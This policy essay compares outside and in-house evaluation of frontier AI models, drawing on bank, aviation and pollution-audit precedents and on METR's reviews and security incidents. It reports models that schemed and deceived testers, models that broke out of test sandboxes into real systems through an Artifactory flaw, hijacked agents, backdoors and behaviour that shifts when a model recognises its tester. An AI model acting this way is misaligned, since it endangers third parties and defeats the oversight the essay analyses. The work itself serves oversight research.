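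Examiners can still miss what a bank keeps from them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, although the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the portfolio out of reports to the office and described it misleadingly. They also blamed the office for not investigating notices that the bank was breaching its risk limits.

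Supervisors sometimes identify problems but don't make the firm fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities, and had not made the bank move quickly enough to fix the ones they did identify.

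One cause of such timidity is capture, in which officials come to see things as the company does. A 2009 report that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned on its own supervision found examiners who deferred too much to the banks. Critics of embedded private evaluators worry about capture, but government employees can be captured too.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation comes closest to the arrangement that supporters of this position want. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Under the system in place for the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who represented the FAA, and the FAA supervised the company's programme.

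Delegation of this kind goes back decades, and American airlines became very safe over that time. But delegation failed badly with the 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further.

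The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told investigators that they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had similarly concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess it independently.

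The House transportation committee's final report, also from 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

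Even when the FAA had the information, it didn't always act on it. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. It then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts.

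Gomez and colleagues cite the 737 MAX to show that auditors must check what staff do as well as what the procedures say. That is sensible, but the official findings on the crashes point more to the regulator having approved a system that had changed since its own engineers last looked at it closely. A frontier AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

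Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and those employees can contact the agency directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with the authorised staff. An AI law could copy most of this by giving a developer's internal testers a protected way to contact the regulator and requiring the developer to report significant changes to a model after testing.

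### Secrets, expertise and politics

Supporters of public supervision can fairly claim that it spreads secrets less widely. Requiring private assessors would let more organisations see confidential material, since governments would probably keep testing models too. American officials who leak a company's trade secrets can also lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, a stronger deterrent than most non-disclosure agreements. The advantage shrinks if the agency repeats tests thoroughly, because it would then need much of the same access as a private evaluator.

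Security clearances are a more distinctive advantage of government testing. A tester may need to know classified facts to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and a government can have people who know those facts test the model. Private evaluators can sometimes get clearances too, but only if the government grants them.

Public agencies have less expertise, as Brundage and colleagues warn, and the American agency's budget of $10 million gives no reason to doubt it. The British institute has recruited a large technical staff, which suggests that the problem is mostly a lack of money and political will. But a country would have to sustain that effort through changes of government, and the American agency struggled to do so within a single presidency.

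Politics is the harder problem, because it can make supervision too lenient or too harsh. A government that wants to win a technological race may tell its testers to hurry or keep quiet. A government in a dispute with a company may declare its model dangerous without good evidence. Private assessors depend on their clients, but a bad one affects only the developers that hire it, while a compromised national regulator affects every developer in the country. A statute could provide some protection by giving the head of the agency a fixed term and requiring the agency to publish its findings. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could establish and fund such an independent authority in the United States.

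A regulator also has to avoid letting the developer decide what it sees. It can choose which tests to repeat after the company has submitted its results, run them on the version that customers or staff are using, and interview the internal testers without their managers present. For work beyond its own expertise, it can appoint outside specialists, as the AI Act allows. These specialists would still be private evaluators, but the developer would not have chosen or paid them.

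## Whether outside evaluators find what developers miss

People who favor outside evaluators assume that these evaluators will notice problems the developer's staff overlook, or report problems the developer would rather not mention. Several published cases support this, though nearly all come from companies that invited the outsiders in. The best experiment on how to hire outside auditors, conducted in Indian factories, suggests that an audit achieves little if the audited company picks and pays the auditor.

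### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two sections and had very different access for each.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

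Anthropic argued for a low risk rating on the grounds that its models probably weren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

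This makes the rating much less reassuring. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when the next model arrives, but if the risk is low because the model isn't very capable, it will probably rise with each release. The reviewers also read the internal version, where examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Besides the private version of the report, it had extensive internal data from its embedded assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

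In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less sure in its private report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

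The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty where it mattered most. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

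In this case METR told the public that a franker version existed. It didn't find something Anthropic had missed, because Anthropic's staff had written that version themselves. An internal audit team could have spotted the same discrepancy and taken it to the board, but it would have had no obvious way to tell anyone else.

### What outside testing has changed

METR's reviews have mostly led to changes in documents. Anthropic revised its 2025 pilot report during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR revised the review too. After METR criticized the February report's section on automated research, it published a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. One criticism, which proved important within months, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before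 it could do all of it.

Better documents are useful, but these reviews came too late to affect a launch. METR reviewed the February report in May, after customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for months.

Attacks on safeguards have produced clearer results. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, tried the same at OpenAI and, according to METR, also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Both companies employ far more security staff than METR has employees, so these are good examples of outsiders finding what insiders had missed.

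Government testers have found similar flaws. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said US CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other tools for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters.

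Cases where outsiders changed a release are harder to find, and the nearest involves Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic worked on the problem and released a later version. But according to the model's system card, Anthropic's own staff had already seen much the same behaviour in the early version. Apollo's warning may have made the problem more urgent, but Anthropic would probably have fixed it anyway.

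Outsiders can also help without finding anything themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They might not have looked there if they hadn't been gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

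The same incidents show that outsiders can introduce risks. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported on 4 August that it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both later reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. That is a bigger change than any review has produced, but it followed a summer of incidents, most of which the companies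 had disclosed themselves.

This record probably looks better than it is, for two reasons. Companies like to announce flaws that a partner found and they fixed the next day, but have little reason to announce that a partner spent a month finding nothing. And a newcomer's successful attack shows the value of a fresh perspective, which a company could also get by moving its own security staff between teams. Few of these cases required an independent tester, though the discrepancy over research speed did, because someone had to be willing to publish it.

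### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what independence adds comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required many polluting factories to hire outside auditors since the 1990s. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

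They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory no longer controlled the money.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
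- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the firms already knew how to measure pollution and had misreported it because of their incentives.

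The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment compared two ways of hiring outside auditors. It did not compare outsiders with a factory's own staff, so it can't show that outside assessment beats internal testing. It does show that compulsory third-party audits can be close to worthless, as Gujarat's were while the factories hired the auditors. The Illinois audit will have neither random assignment nor repeat checks, though critics will at least be able to examine the published reports.

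The results apply only partly to AI. A particulate reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second technician can measure the same chimney the next week. An attempt to break a model's safeguards is fairly similar, because someone else can repeat the attack. A judgment that a model is unlikely to be misaligned is much harder to reproduce, because two honest experts may disagree and no instrument can show which of them is right.

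Random assignment is also harder to use on a small scale. It worked in Gujarat with hundreds of factories and many auditors, but with six AI developers and perhaps three organisations able to assess loss of control, it might send the same evaluator to the same company year after year.

The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine or close a factory. Accurate reports probably reduced pollution because the owners expected the regulator to act on them. A more accurate assessment of an AI model might have much less effect if it went only to a board committee, as the White House Accord proposes.

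Duflo and colleagues also tested most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. For AI, the repeat checks look easiest to copy. A government laboratory without the staff to rerun all of an evaluator's tests could rerun a random tenth, and the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which tenth.

### How independent METR is

Most of the evidence that outsiders improve AI risk assessment comes from METR, so it matters whether METR is independent of the companies it reviews. Gyges argues that it isn't and gives five reasons.

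METR has disclosed that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

**Free use of models.** Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges does not suspect that METR would resell the tokens, but points out that they are worth a lot of money. METR also accepted free tokens for its autumn work at Anthropic and used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

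Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

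**Size.** METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote in September, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.

**Revocable access.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it.

The last two points are the hardest to answer. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which is enough to investigate one question well but far too little to monitor a whole company. Only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

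The funding argument is weaker. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and a donor's shares in Anthropic would influence it less directly than a fee from Anthropic. Still, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it would be consistent to apply the same standard to an evaluator's largest donors.

Gyges goes too far in accusing Amodei of proposing METR to sabotage real oversight. The facts in the article show that the arrangement is weak, but they are little evidence of why Amodei proposed it. METR has never claimed to be a regulator. Its recent reviews begin by stating what it saw and what Anthropic could veto or redact, which is more than most auditors disclose about their clients.

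METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its connections are. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have called Anthropic's argument far from adequate, or revealed that its private estimates were less reassuring than its public ones. On the other hand, METR has accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in at least four reviews since October 2025. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk really was low, but so would a slightly lenient one that criticised the reasoning freely and never challenged the rating. Outsiders can't tell which kind METR is until it reviews a rating that later turns out to be wrong.

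Embedding evaluators with a developer raises the risk of capture, which Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards warn about. The eleven-week assessment showed no sign of it, since METR was still willing to contradict Anthropic on a sensitive point. But capture usually takes years, so comparing METR's reviews from 2028 with those from 2026 would be a better test.

### Models that recognise the tester

Even an impartial evaluator can get the wrong answer, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason. This weakens any conclusion about how the model behaves the rest of the time. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about this problem.

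In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues on a related problem, whether models change their behaviour depending on who appears to be using them. Models often have information that could identify the user. Programming tools such as Claude Code give the model the user's email address, and some models can identify an author from writing style alone.

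Zhong and colleagues tried 280 identities on 24 models across four tasks, according to the newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026). Famous figures in AI caused small but statistically significant shifts, often even when the model's output gave no sign that it had recognised them. When the identity was a well-known AI researcher or someone from certain AI organisations, a model could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, report less confidence about its own behaviour, and more often reason before answering. The effects varied between models and between individuals.

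These shifts could mislead an evaluator in either direction. Suppose a famous safety researcher asks a model for help with something dangerous. If the model treats the researcher as more trustworthy than a stranger, it may answer a request it would refuse from other people, and the researcher will think the safeguards are weaker than they are. But if the model reasons more carefully for the researcher than for ordinary users, it may make fewer careless mistakes and look safer than it is in daily use.

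Small average effects are unlikely to overturn a result with a wide margin. They matter more when a model scores close to a threshold or when it reacts strongly to the particular tester.

The finding favours neither outside nor in-house testing, because unusual answers may go to an evaluator with a METR email address or to an Anthropic employee with an Anthropic one. Both can easily reduce the problem by testing from ordinary-looking accounts and repeating some tests under several names. Writing style is harder to disguise, though a tester could have someone else reword the questions.

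Studying records of real use is another way around the problem, because the records don't come from a staged test. Insiders and embedded evaluators can do this, but an outsider who only sends questions to a model can't. Records of use inside the company, though, show how a model treats the company's employees, which may differ from how it treats the public.

### The comparison that would decide it

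None of these cases compares outsiders and insiders doing the same job. A developer could make that comparison by giving an internal team and an outside team the same model, the same access and the same amount of time. Each team would submit its findings to a third party before seeing the other's. A panel that didn't know which team had found each flaw would then grade the flaws by severity, so that ten trivial bugs didn't outweigh one dangerous one.

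The overlap between the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams had missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the insiders find *a* flaws, the outsiders find *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, the total number is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the insiders find 20, the outsiders find 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and in practice both teams will find the easy ones.

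A more controlled test would plant flaws in a model for evaluators to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did something like this at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no training data, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that access may matter more than who employs the evaluator.

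Two more teams would help to separate independence from fresh eyes: outsiders whom the developer chooses and pays, and employees who have never worked on the model. The results would bear on the policy choice fairly directly:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find serious flaws that both internal teams miss | Requiring outside assessment |
| Outsiders whom the developer chose and paid report fewer flaws than outsiders it didn't | Requiring it only with random assignment and pooled payment |
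| Employees new to the model find as much as the outsiders | Internal testing under a regulator |
| The original internal team finds nearly everything | Leaving outside assessment voluntary |

One trial on one model wouldn't be enough, and a developer that knew it was taking part would probably assign its best staff to it. But major releases come every few months, so a few willing companies could run a dozen trials within two years. Illinois could have had some results before its first audits in 2028 if its law had required the trials, and it still has time to ask for them.

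## Whether outside access endangers model weights

Most outside evaluators never hold a frontier model's weights, so a thief who broke into their systems would find no model to copy. Outside assessment puts the weights in serious danger only if the developer gives evaluators copies or lets them see enough of the internals to rebuild the weights. Misuse is harder to prevent than theft, because evaluators often need a version of the model with its safeguards off, and anyone who steals an evaluator's login may be able to use that version.

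### How an assessment could go wrong

If a developer gives an evaluator a copy of the weights, a thief can take them from either organisation. Theft may not require much skill, since somebody could upload the file to a badly configured cloud server by mistake. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the model to remove whatever caution it learned.

A thief who can't reach the weights may still steal an evaluator's credentials, such as the API key that software uses to log in to a developer's models. The thief can then use the model until somebody notices and cancels the key. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the threats to remote testing by how capable an attacker has to be and how much the threat depends on malicious intent. The lowest threat on both scales is an evaluator accidentally posting a key in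 public. The highest is a state breaking into the evaluator's systems, through flaws that the software's makers don't know about, to steal weights or manipulate the evaluation. Phishing emails and contractors with a grudge fall in between.

An evaluator could also be dishonest, or a foreign government could coerce an honest one by threatening their relatives. Either evaluator would already have a login and may not need to steal anything. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who gets a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. The weights would stay on the developer's servers.

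A rival can use a model's answers alone to imitate it, by training another model on them. This is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the ordinary programming interface. An evaluator's account would be more useful for distillation than a customer's if it gave access to an unreleased model or a full chain of thought. The resulting model would still only approximate the original.

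### Why evaluators want more than answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the case for deeper access that much later work builds on. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an evaluator who can only ask it questions has to guess which inputs matter. A model with a backdoor, for example, might misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase, and it could pass thousands of tests that don't include that phrase.

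Black-box testing also makes it hard to tell why a model responded as it did. If a model doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The reason matters if the weights are stolen, because a thief can run the model without the filter.

An evaluator who can work with the internals has several better methods:

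- **Gradients** show how small changes to an input would affect the output, so a computer can search for harmful inputs much faster than by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.
- **Fine-tuning** means training the model a little further. A small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training, which shows the evaluator what a thief could get out of it.
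- **Interpretability tools** look for concepts in the model's internal activity. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If no tool can tell from the internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence of even-handedness than a pile of sample answers.

Anthropic's experiment with hidden objectives fits this argument. But the team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show how much access to the weights helped.

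*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access because repeated questioning is easy, shows how a system would behave in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Black-box tests can prove that a model has a fault, but they are much weaker evidence that it has none.

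Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any test on the model's internals, but only through an interface that prevents copying the weights. Copying the model is the only technique listed in their paper that this arrangement rules out. A developer could therefore allow very deep testing without letting the weights leave its servers.

### What each level of access exposes

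Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. They propose these levels as a way to interpret "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1: black-box** | Questions and answers, the chain of thought, versions from earlier in training, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch filters off | Obvious weaknesses, and roughly how much the model could help with a dangerous task if it didn't refuse | The unprotected version, and ways around the safeguards |
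| **AL2: grey-box** | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each answer, and the filters' responses | Abilities hidden by safety training, rare dangerous answers, gaps in the filters | Clues to the model's size and design, and recipes for removing its safeguards |
| **AL3: white-box** | All of AL2, plus full access to internal activity, gradients and filters, and complete reports of the developer's own tests | Backdoors, harmful behaviour that questioning misses, deliberate underperformance | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights, unless the interface prevents it |

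The probabilities available at AL2 help evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. With millions of people using the model, that answer would come up regularly, but an evaluator who asked 1,000 times would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who could read the probability of each word could calculate the chance of that answer directly.

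AL1 is the lowest level, but it is not especially safe because it includes a helpful-only model, which is the most tempting thing to misuse. The label "AL1" could also be misread in a contract, because Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three labels but put the raw chain of thought in AL2. The two sides should list what the evaluator will get instead of relying on the label.

Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could offer AL2 access now, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. They are more cautious about AL3. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

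Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix is more detailed. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each type of security risk. The ratings most relevant to theft and misuse are below, with a dash where the matrix marks a risk as not applicable.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
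|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking questions and seeing outputs** | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Reading internals** | High | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| **Changing internals** | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| **System settings** | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Training data** | – | Medium | Low | Medium | – |
| **Test data and results** | – | Low | Medium | Medium | – |
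| **Tools and outside connections** | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| **Computing infrastructure** | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. The ratings don't measure how often attacks happen, so a developer can't add them up to decide whether an assessment is worth the risk. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and the views of experts they consulted, and they call them indicative.

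The matrix rates the risk of theft as "high" only for reading a model's internals. It rates the risk from asking the model questions as "medium", mainly because of distillation. But it puts an evaluator who sees a little internal activity through an interface in the same row as one who has the file of weights. This hides the most important difference between them, which is that only the second evaluator has the weights.

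The rating for changing a model's internals also depends on how access is arranged. Letting an evaluator alter the model that customers use would be very dangerous. For a fine-tuning test, though, the developer can set up an isolated copy on its own servers and delete it afterwards. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend isolated fine-tuning.

### METR's two security incidents

METR is an attractive target for hackers because it works with several developers at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year that it considered near-misses.

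In the March incident, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the server. An attacker asked an agent to reveal its API key, then used the key for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 of usage. The developer had given METR the credits for free.

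The key worked only for public models, so the attacker got only what a paying customer could have bought. But METR took a long time to notice, because its own tests use so much computing power and produce so many odd errors that the extra traffic didn't stand out. METR also received no bill that could have alerted it, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database. A bug in the tool made it possible to read unpublished results, which by mistake included some output from sensitive models.

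The hackers tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data. An independent researcher found the bug and told METR, which paid a bounty. By then METR had taken the tool offline once as a precaution and put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings about the March theft. METR's list of the sensitive material it handles includes keys to unreleased models and information about how developers train them, but doesn't mention weights. So even a complete breach probably wouldn't have let anyone run a stolen copy of Claude or GPT.

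The March incident could still have been serious, because METR also holds keys to models without their usual safeguards, and three weeks of access to such a model might have been enough to plan an attack. METR keeps these keys behind stricter barriers, and as far as it knows, nobody got through them. But the attacker seems to have been looking for any key that worked, so the incident was a weak test of those barriers.

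### Leaks through partners and at developers

Meta's LLaMA is the clearest example of model weights leaking through outsiders. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved researchers, and someone published its weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had sent out copies without effective restrictions. A developer can avoid doing this by letting evaluators log in to its own servers.

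A leak in April 2026 involved access to a model rather than its weights. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 large technology companies because of its hacking ability. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP report, says a small group from a private online forum got in through the system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors. One member of the group worked for a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

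The group reportedly kept using Mythos, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic has since revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. None of these reports describes the contractor as an evaluator, but an evaluator's account could be misused in the same way, and the misuse would matter more if the account gave access to the model without its safeguards.

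Developers have had their own breaches. Hurel and colleagues describe a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models. Keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the alleged theft.

The incidents of summer 2026 allow a closer comparison, because similar failures occurred at outside evaluators and inside a developer. *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in one of OpenAI's. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner for leaving its tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026)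 describes how a misconfiguration by Irregular let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 break into another organisation.

The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, began in OpenAI's own test environment, which was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software called Artifactory and used it to reach a machine that was online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission a month before on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

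These incidents put other organisations at risk, but none of the accounts mentions stolen weights. They are relevant because dangerous tests often run with fewer safeguards than the public product has. OpenAI (2026) says that safeguards are deliberately lowered in some cyber evaluations to measure what a model can do. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have added a layer of defence that was missing in its own incidents. Both outsiders and employees have to be able to contain a model that is running with reduced safeguards.

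Irregular was involved in three companies' incidents, which shows that when there are so few evaluators, one firm's mistake can affect several developers. A mandate would at first send more work to the same firms. But when one of them improved its security, several developers would benefit.

These few cases don't show whether evaluators are safer or riskier than developers. Developers have far more people with access, companies don't disclose every breach, and evaluators have rarely held the weights of closed models. The lack of a known theft through a hired evaluator is therefore mildly reassuring about remote access, but it is almost no evidence of what would happen if a law made developers hand over copies.

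### How extra copies add to the risk

A simple calculation shows why the number of copies matters. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often a frontier developer or evaluator would lose a model.

Suppose each organization that holds a copy of the weights, including the developer, has an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of it in a given year. With *n* organizations, the chance that at least one loses control of its copy that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

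| Illustrative arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|
| Only the developer has a copy | 0.5% |
| Three bodies have copies | About 1.5% |
| Ten bodies have copies | About 4.9% |
| The developer has a 0.5% risk, and nine evaluators with copies have a 2% risk each | About 17% |
| Only the developer has a copy, but nine evaluators' remote connections each add a 0.02% risk | About 0.7% |

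If ten bodies kept their copies for five years, the chance of a leak would reach about 22%. A thief needs only one copy, and evaluators may have weaker security than a large developer (fourth row).

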